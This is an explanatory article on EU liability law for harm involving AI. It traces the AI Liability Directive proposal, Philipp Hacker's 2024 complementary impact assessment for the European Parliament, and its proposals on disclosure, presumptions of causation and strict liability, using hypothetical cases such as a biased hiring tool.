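# The European Parliament's 2024 complementary impact assessment of the AI Liability Directive

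## The proposed directive and why Parliament ordered a second assessment (2020 to summer 2024)

In September 2024, the European Parliamentary Research Service published a study by the law professor Philipp Hacker on the AI Liability Directive. The European Commission had proposed the directive two years earlier to make it easier to claim compensation for harm involving AI. Hacker concluded that the proposal was still necessary but too narrow, and recommended replacing it with a broader law on software liability. The Commission withdrew the proposal in October 2025.

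In the EU, the Commission drafts laws, and the Parliament and the Council, which represents the national governments, amend and adopt them. The Commission normally publishes an impact assessment with its draft. Hacker's study was a complementary impact assessment, which a committee of the Parliament can order when it wants to fill gaps in the Commission's assessment.

### Why harm involving AI is hard to litigate

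A person harmed by a stranger usually relies on national tort law, and most tort claims are based on fault. The victim has to prove the damage, a careless or intentional wrong by the defendant, and a causal link between the two. Strict liability does not depend on fault. Whoever runs certain risky activities pays for the resulting harm, usually on the reasoning that this person benefits from exposing the public to the risk. Product liability, which the EU has harmonised since 1985, is a third basis for claims. The manufacturer pays for harm from a defective product if the victim proves the defect and its link to the damage. One road accident can produce all three claims, against the careless driver, the car's owner and the carmaker.

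AI causes the most trouble for fault-based claims. In its *Impact Assessment Report* (2022), the European Commission gives the example of a company that runs autonomous cleaning robots in a city. One robot fails to make out a colourful pushchair against a similarly patterned advertising banner, hits the pushchair and injures the baby. The vision software may have misread the scene. Its supplier may have failed to provide an update, or the cleaning company may have failed to install it. The employee who supervises the fleet remotely may have missed something, or an outsider may have tampered with the sensors. The Commission thought an expert with access to the robot's logs could perhaps rule out some of these causes, but probably could not trace the collision to any one of them. It put the extra cost of technical expertise in such cases at EUR 4,149 on average.

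A company selling across the EU also faces 27 sets of liability rules, because the law of the country where the damage occurs normally governs the claim. The Commission expected these rules to diverge further, because the AI strategies of Czechia, Italy, Malta, Poland and Portugal all mentioned initiatives on liability.

All this was a forecast, and the European Commission conceded that it knew of no court case in which the problem had arisen, since most of these systems were not yet on the market. It relied on commissioned studies and a public consultation, in which 74% of 227 respondents agreed that victims could struggle to prove their case against opaque and complex AI. Even among businesses, more agreed (41%) than disagreed (28%). These responses are decent evidence that people expected a problem, but we can infer little from them about its size.

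### What Parliament asked for in 2020

Parliament had wanted a much stronger law than one that made claims easier to prove. In its 2020 resolution *Civil liability regime for artificial intelligence*, steered by the German conservative Axel Voss, Parliament asked the Commission for a regulation, an EU law that applies directly in every member state, and attached a full draft. Members backed the resolution by 626 votes to 25, with 40 abstentions, according to Parliament's summary of the vote.

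The draft applied to operators, whom Parliament compared to car owners. An operator was anyone who controls the risk of running a system and benefits from its operation. The term also covered a company that continuously shapes the system by supplying data and support, unless product liability law already covered that company. Operators of high-risk systems, which an annex was to list, would be strictly liable. They could not defend themselves by arguing that they had taken care or that the system had acted autonomously; only force majeure would excuse them. They would also have to carry liability insurance.

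In exchange, Parliament capped damages at EUR 2 million for death or injury, and at EUR 1 million for property damage or for serious immaterial harm that led to a verifiable economic loss. Each cap covered everyone harmed by the same operation of a system, so twenty badly injured bystanders would have shared at most EUR 2 million, or an average of EUR 100,000 each.

Operators of any system not on the list would still be liable only if they were at fault, but they would have to prove that they were not, for instance by showing that they had chosen a suitable system, monitored it and installed all the updates.

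### What the Commission proposed in 2022

The European Commission's *AI Liability Directive* (2022) was a lighter instrument, a directive that each country would have to write into its own law, and it created no new ground of liability. National law would still define fault and damage, and countries could keep rules that were more generous to victims. The proposal changed only how claimants obtain evidence and what courts may presume from it. Its categories came from the AI Act, the EU's safety law for AI, which was then still a draft. Apart from its bans, the AI Act sets its strictest duties for a list of "high-risk" systems.

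Under Article 3, a person who suspected that a high-risk system had caused damage would first ask its provider (the developer) or its professional user for the relevant evidence. If they refused, the person could ask a court to order disclosure, even before suing, by presenting enough facts to make a claim plausible. The court could order only necessary and proportionate disclosure, with protection for trade secrets. Once a lawsuit was under way, the court could order companies outside the case to disclose evidence only if the claimant had already made all proportionate attempts to get it from the defendant.

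If a defendant in a claim for damages disobeyed such an order, the court would presume that the defendant had breached the duty of care that the missing evidence was meant to prove. The defendant could rebut this presumption with evidence. Refusing the victim's initial private request would not trigger the presumption.

Article 4 dealt with causation. The court would presume a link between the defendant's fault and what the AI system did, or failed to do, if three conditions held:

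1. The claimant had proved a breach of a duty of care, or the court had presumed one under Article 3, and the purpose of that duty was to protect directly against the damage that occurred.
2. It was reasonably likely, in the circumstances, that the breach had influenced the system's output.
3. The claimant had proved that the output, or the lack of one, gave rise to the damage.

A provider's failure to file documents with an authority would not be enough in a claim for physical injury. Letting a system run outside its permitted area could be enough if the accident happened there.

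For high-risk systems, the proposal narrowed the first condition. In a claim against a provider, only certain breaches of the AI Act would count: poor training data, insufficient transparency, a design that prevented effective human oversight, inadequate accuracy, robustness or cybersecurity, or failure to correct or recall a faulty system. In a claim against a professional user, it would be enough that the user had ignored the instructions or fed the system irrelevant data. The defendant could also block the presumption by showing that the claimant had reasonable access to enough evidence and expertise to prove the link.

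For all other systems, the presumption applied only if the court found it excessively difficult for the claimant to prove the link. People using AI privately faced the presumption only if they had materially interfered with how the system operated, or had failed to set its operating conditions when they were required and able to do so. Every defendant could try to rebut the presumption.

Suppose the parents in the robot case obtain the instructions for use and prove that the cleaning company sent the robot out in lighting too poor for its cameras. They can easily show that the collision injured the baby. If the robot is a high-risk system, the court would then presume that the bad lighting led to the collision, and the company would have to prove otherwise, for example by showing that a passer-by had pushed the robot.

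In this example, the parents still had to prove the breach, which the European Commission acknowledged could be difficult in practice when the defendant was the provider. The right to disclosure was supposed to help, but it covered only high-risk systems. The impact assessment used autonomous drones as an example of potentially harmful systems outside the AI Act's requirements. Someone hurt by one would have had to rely on national law to get the records.

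The proposal also left out cases in which AI merely advises a person who then acts, such as a doctor following a suggested diagnosis. The Commission reasoned that such harm can be traced to a human decision, so causation is no harder to prove than usual. This reasoning seems right about causation but weaker about fault. A doctor who reasonably relied on a bad recommendation may have breached no duty, and the directive would not have helped the patient pursue the developer.

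### The Commission's three options

The European Commission had compared three packages. The first eased the burden of proof. The second added strict liability for operators of AI with a special risk profile, such as autonomous vehicles or drones, possibly with compulsory insurance. The Commission chose the third, which eased the burden of proof first and left the decision on strict liability to a later review. Countries would have had two years to put the directive into national law, and the review was due five years after that, so a decision on strict liability, Parliament's main request, would have come about seven years after the directive entered into force.

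| | Eased proof | Eased proof plus strict liability | Staged approach (chosen) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall score | 24 | 21 | 24 |
| Extra liability premiums across the EU, per year | EUR 5.35–16.1 million | EUR 8.89–26.82 million; EUR 12.44–37.57 million with compulsory insurance | EUR 5.35–16.1 million at first |
| Average saving for a victim, per case | about EUR 2,000 | about EUR 2,500 | about EUR 2,000 |
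| Extra litigation cost for a defendant business, per case | EUR 200–1,600 | EUR 100–1,500 | EUR 200–1,600 |

Each score is the sum of marks on six criteria, each on a scale from minus five to plus five. The staged approach tied with easing the burden of proof alone, although the European Commission wrote in the memorandum attached to the proposal that the staged approach "ranks highest". The tie-breaker was political, because a promised review went some way towards meeting Parliament's request and the wishes of citizens and consumer groups.

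Cost does not explain the rejection of strict liability either. On the high estimates, strict liability with compulsory insurance would have added about EUR 21 million a year to the premiums expected under eased proof. Businesses and others already paid EUR 42 billion for general liability cover. The second option lost one point each on legal certainty, coherence and proportionality, mainly because officials could not yet say which technologies belonged on the list or whether eased proof would leave a gap. Most businesses in the consultation also opposed strict liability. It was reasonable to wait for better information, but officials had not found that strict liability would do more harm than good.

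The main estimated benefit was an extra EUR 500 million to EUR 1.1 billion in the value of the EU's AI market in 2025. Officials calculated this by taking the part of the market that they thought uncertainty over liability would affect, EUR 10.2 billion to EUR 21.3 billion, and multiplying it by 5%. The 5% came from a study by the consultancy Deloitte of cross-border trade in six uses of AI, which had modelled an eased burden of proof only in combination with strict liability. The European Commission acknowledged this, but argued that the gains came mostly from clearer and more uniform rules, which easing the burden of proof would also bring. That may be right, but the main figure in favour of the chosen option still comes from a model of a stronger one. The Commission's Joint Research Centre estimated the effect of easing the burden of proof by itself for only one product, robot vacuum cleaners,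 and found a total welfare gain of EUR 30 million to EUR 54 million. Hacker's study later criticised the Commission's assessment, particularly its treatment of strict liability.

### What the revised Product Liability Directive covers

The Commission proposed the AI Liability Directive together with a revision of the 1985 product liability rules, which moved faster and won Parliament's approval in March 2024. The revised rules, set out in the European Parliament and Council of the European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), treat software as a product, whether on a device or in the cloud, and the developer of an AI system as a manufacturer. Liability does not require fault, and it extends to digital services that a product depends on, such as the traffic data in a navigation system. Victims can recover for physical harm, medically recognised psychological injury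 and the loss of private data. EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to bring their laws into line, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853*.

Much of the harm people fear from AI now falls under a stricter regime than the AI Liability Directive would have offered, but the revised Product Liability Directive has large exclusions. Only natural persons can claim, and not for property that they use exclusively for work. Free and open-source software supplied outside any commercial activity is exempt. Pure economic loss (financial loss that does not follow from injury or property damage), breaches of privacy and discrimination do not by themselves trigger liability. The directive also does not cover claims that somebody used a sound product badly. A job applicant rejected by a biased recruitment system, or a company that loses money because a supplier's AI fails, must still rely on national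 tort law and meet its burden of proof. The AI Liability Directive still mattered most for such cases.

### The pause and the committee's request

Parliament did little with the proposal for nearly two years. According to the European Parliament's *AI liability directive*, its tracking page for the file, discussions stopped until the EU had adopted the AI Act, because much of the proposal depended on the Act's definitions and duties. The EU adopted the Act in June 2024. On 24 July the Commission's staff circulated the European Commission's *AI Liability Directive* (2024), a version adapted to the final Act, in which, for example, the "users" of AI systems became "deployers". The memorandum still gave a projected gain of EUR 500 million to EUR 1.1 billion, based on the same 2021 study.

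Voss was again in charge of the file, this time as the Legal Affairs Committee's rapporteur, the member who steers a proposal through Parliament. Since 2022, the EU's safety duties for AI had come into force and strict liability for defective software was on the way, so it was fair to doubt whether a third law was still needed. The AI Act had also gained rules for general-purpose models, for which the 2022 proposal had no specific provisions. The Commission had updated the proposal's wording but not its impact assessment, and the committee asked the Parliamentary Research Service for a new one.

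## The study's case for a regulation covering all software (September 2024)

The new assessment, Hacker's *Proposal for a directive on adapting non-contractual civil liability rules*, came out on 19 September 2024. Hacker, who holds a chair in law and ethics of the digital society at the European University Viadrina in Germany, wrote it as an external author. Agence Europe's headline, *AI liability directive should be extended and include strict liability*, "according to European Parliament", attributed the recommendations to Parliament, which had not voted on any of them. Committees order such studies as advice, and the advice can conflict. In July 2025 the committee that had ordered Hacker's study received Bertolini's *Artificial Intelligence and Civil Liability* (2025), which recommended a much narrower law.

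Hacker had already called the Commission's approach "half-hearted" and argued for a single regulation on liability for AI and for software more generally in *The European AI Liability Directives* (2022, revised July 2023). The study's main recommendation was predictable from that paper. This does not weaken the study's arguments, but we should not count it as a second, independent opinion.

### What the Commission's assessment left out

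Hacker's first complaint was that the Commission had compared too few options. The law firm Linklaters, in *Tackling AI liability*, lists four that he found missing: a regulation instead of a directive, strict liability with caps on damages, a wider range of presumptions of negligence, and a full reversal of the burden of proof, which the defendant could still rebut. Most of these had been in Parliament's 2020 draft, so the Commission had rejected Parliament's main request without studying the version Parliament had asked for.

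Hacker also called the Commission's cost-benefit analysis abridged, especially for strict liability. This seems right, since the Commission's main estimate of the benefits did not separate the effect of strict liability from the effect of easing the burden of proof. Hacker did not settle the costs and benefits of strict liability either. According to Inside Privacy's *The EU Considers Changing the EU AI Liability Directive*, a summary by lawyers at Covington, he recommended assessing strict liability in more detail, possibly as part of an impact assessment for a regulation.

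Finally, MediaLaws' *Exploring the AI Liability Directive* reports that Hacker found the Commission had ignored the water and energy that AI consumes. An impact assessment should probably count this consumption, though it is less obvious that a liability law can do much about it.

### Why he thought the directive was still needed

The committee mainly wanted to know whether the revised Product Liability Directive had made the AI Liability Directive redundant. Hacker concluded that it had not, because product liability leaves out five kinds of harm, which LexBlog lists:

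- discrimination
- violations of personality rights and other fundamental rights
- damage to property that the victim uses professionally
- pure economic loss
- effects on sustainability, such as rising energy and water use

Later work supports him on the exclusions. The European Law Institute's *Liability for Defective Software Under the New EU Product Liability Regime* (2026) notes that, under the revised directive, users of flawed investment software cannot recover their losses, and people cannot recover for anxiety that falls short of a medically recognised condition. The institute adds that the EU has no harmonised rules on liability for negligently causing personal injury.

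However, the AI Liability Directive would have filled less of this gap than the list suggests because, as MediaLaws points out, national law would still have decided which losses count. Where national tort law does not compensate carelessly caused financial loss, a claim for it would fail even with easier access to evidence. Sustainability is the extreme case, because a claimant would need a national right to sue over a data centre's water use and would then have to trace a personal loss to one AI system. Few such claims seem likely to succeed with or without the directive. The argument for the directive is much stronger for discrimination or damaged business equipment, where victims often have a legal claim but lack the evidence to prove it.

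Hacker also pointed to a gap in who can be sued. Product liability law covers manufacturers and others in the supply chain, while the AI Liability Directive also covered people who use AI, including private individuals. Suppose a man disables the obstacle sensor on his robot mower and it injures a neighbour's child. The mower had no defect when it left the factory, so the parents would naturally sue the man. The gap is small, because the Commission's draft eased the proof of causation against private users only in a few situations like this one.

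Insurers drew the opposite conclusion from the overlap between the two laws. Insurance Europe's *Updated key messages on AILD*, a position paper from the industry's European federation, warns that vague thresholds for evidence would encourage litigation and deter insurers from offering cover. The federation wanted to see the effects of the new product liability rules before the EU added similar ones. Waiting is sensible for physical injuries, where a victim could often use either law, but it does not work for the harms on Hacker's list, because product liability judgments will not show how a victim of discrimination, for example, fares under national tort law.

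### Why the rules should cover all software

Hacker proposed that the rules cover all software, not only AI. According to a summary by the law firm Noerr (2024), he argued that ordinary software can cause the same difficulties in proving fault and causation, so disclosure of evidence and the presumption of causation are justified there too.

In a hypothetical case, the heating control in an office block switches itself off over a freezing weekend, a pipe bursts, and the water ruins the presses of a printing company next door. The program had learned from two years of sensor readings when the building is empty, and nobody can say exactly why it shut down that weekend. The company that manages the block had ignored a warning about a faulty sensor. Because the printing business is a company, it cannot use the Product Liability Directive. It must prove under national law that the manager was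 careless and that this led to the shutdown. The heating control is presumably not a high-risk system, so the Commission's directive would not have given the printing company a right to disclosure. But if the court found the causal link excessively difficult to prove, it could have presumed that the ignored warning led to the shutdown.

If the learning system were replaced by 4,000 rules for frost, public holidays and electricity prices, written by hand by a string of contractors over fifteen years, the flood would be the same. The printers still would not know which rule switched off the heating, or whether the faulty sensor contributed. But this program is probably not AI, in which case the directive would not have helped them. Under Hacker's proposal, as MediaLaws describes it, courts could order disclosure for any type of software, and could presume causation for non-AI software on the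 same condition, that causation is excessively difficult to prove.

Hacker's second reason is that there is no agreement on what counts as AI. He noted in the earlier paper that the draft AI Act's definition would probably cover linear regression, a statistical method that industry has used for decades, and perhaps fairly simple systems of hand-written rules. Some companies also advertise standard software as AI, which could lead victims to sue under the wrong law. In the paper, he wanted anyone who publicly claims to use AI to be open to lawsuits under the AI rules. The study offered lawmakers a choice between covering all software, as the Product Liability Directive does, and publishing guidelines on which systems count as AI. The commentary in MediaLaws prefers an annex with a checklist of technical features, such as autonomy and self-learning, which the EU could update. A checklist would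 make the boundary clearer, but it would still leave out the printers with the hand-written program.

The same commentary contains the best objection to the software proposal. For AI systems that are not high-risk, a court judges whether causation is excessively difficult to prove by looking at features such as autonomy and opacity. Plain software lacks these features or has them to a lesser degree, so it is unclear what the court should look at instead. Developers of high-risk AI can also consult the AI Act to learn what they must do to avoid liability, whereas developers of other software would face the presumption without a comparable list of duties. According to the commentary, this could discourage innovation.

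Hacker's earlier paper gives part of the answer by distinguishing two kinds of opacity. Technical opacity means that even an expert with full access struggles to explain an output. Institutional secrecy means that the company keeps the system and its data to itself. Both apply to the learning program in the example. The main problem with the rule-based program is secrecy, which disclosure fixes because an engineer with the rules and the logs can replay the weekend and see which rule fired. However, Hacker did insist that conventional models with thousands of features can be just as hard to foresee and explain. Logs also go missing. A court could apply a workable test to any program by asking whether an expert who has seen everything available can still reconstruct the event.

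The objection therefore calls for better drafting but does not defeat the proposal. It does affect the proposal's two parts differently. The argument for disclosure applies almost fully to ordinary software, while the presumption would matter in far fewer cases. The worry about missing duties seems overstated, because claimants must normally establish a breach of some duty before the presumption helps them, and the lack of a written list of duties makes that harder for them too.

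### One regulation or 27 national laws

Hacker wanted to replace the Commission's directive with a regulation that applied directly in every member state. According to Inside Privacy, he argued that differences between national versions would hurt developers and consumers, and that the EU had already moved from directives to regulations in the related fields of product safety and market regulation. He suggested turning the Product Liability Directive into a regulation as well.

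His earlier paper relied on the history of data protection. The EU first legislated by directive, national laws diverged, and this was a key reason for choosing a regulation, the GDPR, as the replacement. The comparison is imperfect because the GDPR sets out its own rights and duties, while the AI Liability Directive only attached rules of evidence to claims that exist under national law. If lawmakers had moved the same articles into a regulation, Poland and Portugal would have had identical disclosure rules, but national law would still have decided what counts as careless and which losses the defendant must pay for. To create one European law of software liability, the regulation would have to define fault and damage too.

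Linklaters called the ideas of a regulation and of strict liability "extremely far-reaching and controversial" because they would interfere so much with national liability systems. According to LexBlog, Hacker accepted that a regulation might break with some countries' legal traditions but thought the gain in clarity and innovation justified it. In the 2023 version of his paper, however, he had written that a single regime was unlikely because most governments cherish their own tort law.

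The objection goes beyond national pride, and the regulation's wider scope strengthens it. Software now runs heating, lifts, tills and cars, so a full European code for harm involving software would cover a large share of ordinary accidents. Courts would apply European law when a program lets a pipe freeze and national law when a caretaker does. A narrower regulation would reduce this split. Bertolini criticised the AI Liability Directive for its broad scope and for harmonising tort law unnecessarily. He also preferred a regulation, but one that creates a separate strict liability claim for high-risk AI against a single operator. Such a law could be uniform without changing national rules on fault, but it would not help the printers.

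### From "high-risk" to "high-impact"

Hacker thought that the AI Act's list of high-risk systems, which the Commission had borrowed, was unsuitable for liability because it reflects risks to society as a whole. In an earlier paper, Hacker imagines a society of one million people in which an AI application threatens serious damage to only five. A safety regulator might reasonably leave the application off its list because the total expected harm is low, but the five people still need a way to get compensation. The size of the loss to the person suing matters more to a court than the average loss across the population.

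The study therefore proposed a category of "high-impact" systems, comprising the high-risk systems and three additions. Hacker also wanted the rules to cover systems that the AI Act bans, since a company might deploy one anyway.

**Vehicles and other transport.** This group includes autonomous cars, civil aviation security, marine equipment and rail systems. Lawyers call them "old legislative framework" systems because older sectoral laws govern their safety. A self-driving car can clearly injure or kill people, and the AI Act formally treats the systems in this group as high-risk, but it exempts them from nearly all the duties for high-risk systems. Hacker noticed that the AI Liability Directive's references to those duties would therefore have no effect for these systems. The omission looks like a drafting mistake, and fixing it seems right. Many injured people would notice little difference,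 since some countries already make the keeper of a car strictly liable, and Hacker saw the benefit partly as shifting costs from motor insurers to the manufacturers who control the technology. Lawmakers would also have to say which duties count for the presumption of causation, since the AI Act's do not apply.

The AI Act classifies AI systems as high-risk if they assess risk and set prices for life and health insurance, but not for other kinds of insurance. Hacker argued for adding the rest on the grounds that any risk a rational person insures against must be significant. But people also insure against small losses, such as a lost suitcase. A better reason is that a miscalculated premium for home or liability insurance can leave someone uninsured against a ruinous loss.

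Hacker had changed his mind about general-purpose AI, meaning systems such as ChatGPT that can perform many different tasks. In the earlier paper, he wanted the high-risk rules, including those on liability, to apply to these systems only when somebody deployed them for a specific high-risk use. He argued that providers could not sensibly examine thousands of hypothetical uses in advance. By the time of the study, the AI Act contained duties written for general-purpose models, which a liability law could refer to. That may explain the change, but his earlier argument still applies. The MediaLaws commentary raises the same difficulty, that a provider cannot foresee every use and so cannot foresee every risk. It concludes that the proposal would be feasible only with a clear code of practice on what providers must do. When the commentary appeared, the EU had only a first draft of that code,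 from November 2024.

The new high-impact category is also slightly at odds with the proposal to cover all software. If courts could order disclosure for any program, a victim's access to evidence would no longer depend on whether the system was on the high-impact list. Listing would matter mainly for the presumption of causation, which claimants could invoke for a listed system without first showing that causation was excessively difficult to prove.

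## The liability rules the study proposed: strict liability, presumptions, disclosure and shared responsibility

Hacker firmly recommended strict liability only for the AI systems that the AI Act bans, though accounts of the study differ on this point. According to Agence Europe's headline, the directive should include strict liability, but the article reports only that the Commission should take account of Parliament's 2020 resolution. The study's official abstract says that it discusses a "mixed liability framework" that balances fault-based and strict liability. The headline probably overstates the study, since Hacker also asked for a more detailed assessment of strict liability.

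### Strict liability for banned systems

A company that breaks one of the AI Act's bans faces administrative fines, which do not compensate victims. According to MediaLaws, Hacker offered two ways to fill this gap. The company could be strictly liable, so that the victim would only have to prove that the use of the banned system caused the damage. Alternatively, the court could presume that the company was at fault and that this fault caused the system's output, and the company could not rebut either presumption. In his earlier paper, Hacker called these solutions "practically identical". He reasoned that nobody should use a banned system, however well designed, so the law has no reason to protect companies that use one carefully.

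This seems right, and it places little burden on law-abiding companies. The hard cases are those where it is unclear whether a ban applies. The AI Act prohibits systems that infer workers' emotions, except for medical or safety reasons. A haulage firm that monitors its drivers for signs of stress, honestly believing that the safety exception applies, would be liable without fault if a court disagreed.

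### Strict liability for other systems

Hacker saw three benefits in strict liability for systems that companies may legally use: simpler compensation, developers who bear the costs they cause, and more effective enforcement. He weighed these against a chilling effect on innovation, especially in small companies, and more vexatious lawsuits, especially over immaterial harm. Fundamental rights could also suffer indirectly if companies offered fewer useful systems. MediaLaws adds that Europeans might end up with less safe products from countries with weaker protections. This worry seems less convincing, because foreign developers would normally face the same rules for harm done in the EU.

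MediaLaws criticises the study for listing these interests without proposing how to balance them. The criticism is fair because the assessment was meant to help a committee choose, although Hacker had worked out his own balance in the earlier paper.

There he argued for "truly strict" liability for the developers and professional users of certain high-risk systems. He said "truly" because he thought product liability was strict mostly in name. A claimant who alleges a design defect usually has to show that the manufacturer should have chosen a better design, which is close to proving carelessness. Under truly strict liability, the claimant would have to prove only causation.

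Hacker's main argument came from the economics of tort law. A fault rule encourages a company to take care each time it uses a system, but a careful company does not pay for the additional accidents that result from using the system ten times as often. Under strict liability it pays for every accident, so it also has a reason to limit risky use. Courts would also not have to decide what counts as careful AI development, which is expensive and error-prone while technical standards are missing.

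However, a self-driving car that works properly injures nobody, while some systems are designed to turn people down. Suppose 600 people apply for a payroll job, and a hiring tool scores them and automatically rejects all but the top 20. Even if the tool worked perfectly, all 580 rejected applicants could sue under truly strict liability, including those with no relevant skills.

Hacker distinguished "illegitimate-harm" systems, which should cause no harm when they work correctly, from "legitimate-harm" systems, which unavoidably disadvantage some people. He put autonomous vehicles and medical AI in the first group and proposed truly strict liability for them, with a cap on damages. For the second group, which included credit scoring, insurance pricing and recruitment, courts would presume fault and causation. A company could rebut this by disclosing its training data and fairness measurements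 and showing how they applied to the claimant. Small companies would face only rebuttable presumptions, perhaps for the first three years after a product's launch, and could apply for subsidised insurance.

The distinction is useful, but Hacker's test for it can exclude one of his own examples. He suggested that a system causes legitimate harm if a considerable share of its outputs, for example more than 20%, would damage someone even with perfect predictions. He also counted some face recognition as legitimate harm, such as a system that correctly refuses people entry, but a camera at a stadium gate might correctly turn away only one visitor in 5,000. A better test would be whether imposing the harm is part of the system's purpose, however rarely it happens. That test would also move some medical AI into the legitimate-harm group, such as a tool that decides which patients get the last intensive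 care beds.

### What a rejected applicant would have to prove

Linklaters thought some of the study's other proposals might be more feasible than strict liability. Most of them would make fault-based claims easier to win.

One of the 580 rejected applicants is a bookkeeper with 15 years' experience who spent two years away from work caring for her father. The vendor trained the tool on the careers of people its customers had hired, mostly men without such gaps, and the tool marks her down. The vendor instructs employers to have staff check rejections before they go out, but nobody at the freight company does.

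The revised Product Liability Directive would not help her. She might be able to show that the tool was defective, since, according to the law firm Freshfields, the AI Act's safety rules are a benchmark for liability under that directive. But the directive covers neither discrimination nor pure economic loss, so she could claim only for a medically recognised psychological injury. She could not claim against the freight company, because it only used the tool.

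Under the 2022 proposal, she could pursue both companies if national law recognised her loss. Recruitment tools are on the AI Act's high-risk list, so she could ask a court to order disclosure and, once she had proved a relevant breach, rely on the presumption of causation. But it was unclear whether the presumption would apply to a claim under discrimination law, because it covered only fault-based claims and the EU's Court of Justice has repeatedly held that liability under the discrimination directives does not depend on fault. In the earlier paper, Hacker noted that the Commission seemed to treat discrimination as a kind of fault, and he wanted the text to clarify this. According to MediaLaws, he asked for the same clarification in the study.

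| | Revised Product Liability Directive | 2022 proposal | The study's version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the law cover her loss? | No, apart from a recognised psychological injury | National law decides | National law decides, but the rules expressly apply to discrimination |
| What must she show to get documents? | A plausible claim for a covered loss | A plausible claim | The harm and the involvement of AI |
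| What must she prove about the companies? | A defect in the tool | The vendor's skewed data or the employer's missing check | The vendor's skewed data or the employer's missing check |
| Who proves that the skewed data affected her score? | Irrelevant unless the law covers her loss | The court presumes it if an influence is reasonably likely | The court presumes it if an influence is reasonably likely |
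| Who proves that the missing check led to her rejection? | Irrelevant, as the employer is not the manufacturer | She does | The court presumes it |

Even with every presumption in her favour, the bookkeeper would still have to show what she lost by being rejected. With a fair tool, she would have been one of 20 people interviewed, and she might not have got the job.

### Access to evidence

The bookkeeper has only a rejection email. She does not know how the other applicants scored or what the tool measured, so she would struggle to show that a discrimination claim is plausible. Hacker based his criticism of the plausibility test on experience with discrimination law. Under that law, the burden of proof shifts to the employer once the claimant presents facts that suggest discrimination, but many claimants cannot present such facts. The Court of Justice held in *Meister* that claimants have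 no right to the employer's information, although a court may count the employer's refusal to disclose it as one sign of discrimination.

Under the lower threshold the study proposed, a claimant would have to show only that she had suffered harm and that an AI system was involved. According to Inside Privacy, she might also have to show that it was "not implausible" that the AI had caused the harm. The bookkeeper could probably meet this test with her email and confirmation that the company had used the tool.

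The other 579 rejected applicants could do the same. When a robot hits a pushchair, the injury suggests that something went wrong, whereas rejection is the normal result of applying for a popular job. The extra condition does not help, because the tool obviously caused all 580 rejections. Hacker thought in the earlier paper that requiring proof of damage and AI involvement would be enough to protect companies from vexatious lawsuits. That is plausible for accidents but not for systems that routinely reject people, which he had put in a separate category. For these systems, courts could first order the vendor to hand over a standard file with the tool's error rates for different groups, and require a more specific reason before ordering anything else. The AI Act already requires providers of high-risk systems to document much of this, so the file would cost little to produce.

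Hacker also wanted companies to present the evidence in a form that consumers or their lawyers can understand. The AI Act's technical documentation is written for experts, and a claimant who receives thousands of pages has to pay someone to find out whether they contain anything useful. MediaLaws supports the requirement but argues that it would work fully only if the law also made developers build explainable systems, since a vendor could otherwise provide a readable summary of a model that nobody understands.

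The Commission's disclosure rule covered only evidence that the defendant had at its disposal, so a vendor that had illegally failed to measure its tool's effect on women might have nothing to disclose. In the earlier paper, Hacker also proposed extending the duty to any evidence the law required the defendant to have, even if the defendant had to create it for the lawsuit. He wanted companies to bear the consequences of choosing a model too opaque to yield that evidence.

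Competitors might sue to obtain trade secrets, so the lower threshold would not apply to them and they would still have to make their claim plausible. MediaLaws objects that it is unclear who counts as a competitor, since a claimant may become one later. The bookkeeper, for example, might found a recruitment software company or pass the documents to a friend who runs one. MediaLaws therefore calls for a strict definition that takes future competitors into account, and for bans on reusing the information or passing it on.

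The bans seem more important than the definition, because courts can limit who sees a document and punish anyone who misuses it, but they cannot predict what each claimant will do in five years. The Commission's proposal already allowed courts to protect trade secrets, and Hacker's earlier paper recommended learning from American courts, which can let a party withhold a secret or reveal it only in a specified way. With these limits, a narrow definition covering companies that already sell similar systems would probably be enough.

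### Presumptions of causation

If the court orders disclosure, the bookkeeper's expert finds the skewed training data, and that data breaches the AI Act, the court presumes that it affected her score, much as it would have under the 2022 proposal. The study's proposals make more difference to her claim against the freight company, which failed to check the rejections.

The Commission's presumption covered the causal link between the defendant's breach and the system's output. But the tool had already scored the bookkeeper by the time someone should have checked her file, so the freight company could rebut the presumption by pointing out that her score would have been the same with or without a check. She would need to prove that a competent reviewer would have noticed the mistake and stopped the email, which the presumption did not cover.

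Hacker had identified this problem in the earlier paper, and the study proposed a presumption for failures of human oversight. It would apply to providers that breach their duty under Article 14 of the AI Act to make oversight possible, and to deployers that breach their duty under Article 26 to carry it out. Inside Privacy describes a presumed link between the failure and the harmful output. With that link alone, the employer could still use its defence. To overcome the defence, the presumption has to link the breach to the damage, as Hacker proposed in the earlier paper.

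Corrected in this way, the presumption would give employers a reason to take oversight seriously, but courts would still have to decide what a proper check involves. Reviewing 580 rejections at two minutes each takes more than 19 hours, and a tired reviewer who sees a low score next to an employment gap may well agree with the tool. The company could argue that a reasonable check would also have missed the mistake. As Hacker noted, standards for proper oversight are lacking, which makes it unfair to leave the whole burden of proof with the applicant.

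The study also proposed a presumption against the makers of the most powerful general-purpose models. Article 55 of the AI Act requires them to evaluate models with "systemic risk", mitigate the risks and document serious incidents. LexBlog reports that if a maker breached these duties, the court would presume a causal link between the breach and a specific harmful output. MediaLaws points out that the duty to mitigate leaves room for interpretation, so it may be unclear whether a maker has breached it.

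The presumption also fits individual claims poorly. Systemic risks are large-scale dangers, such as serious threats to public health or safety. Under the Commission's draft, a breach counts only if the duty was meant to protect directly against the damage that occurred. If the hiring tool runs on a language model whose maker skipped a test for dangerous chemistry knowledge, that should not help the bookkeeper's claim. A missed test for discrimination might, though the maker could reply that Article 55 was not written to protect individual job applicants. Hacker's own objection to the high-risk list, that it reflects risks to society as a whole, applies equally to Article 55.

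### What should count as a rebuttal

According to Linklaters, Hacker wanted to let defendants rebut the presumption of causation if they later remedied their breach of the AI Act. This makes sense if the remedy came before the harm. If the vendor retrained its tool on balanced data in March and the tool rejected the bookkeeper in May, the old data probably did not cause her rejection. Retraining the tool in June, after the rejection, should not help the vendor's defence.

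However, defendants should not automatically escape liability by pointing out that all machine learning models make mistakes. Otherwise, the vendor could always argue that a tool trained on perfect data might also have rejected the bookkeeper, and this argument would defeat the presumption in almost every case.

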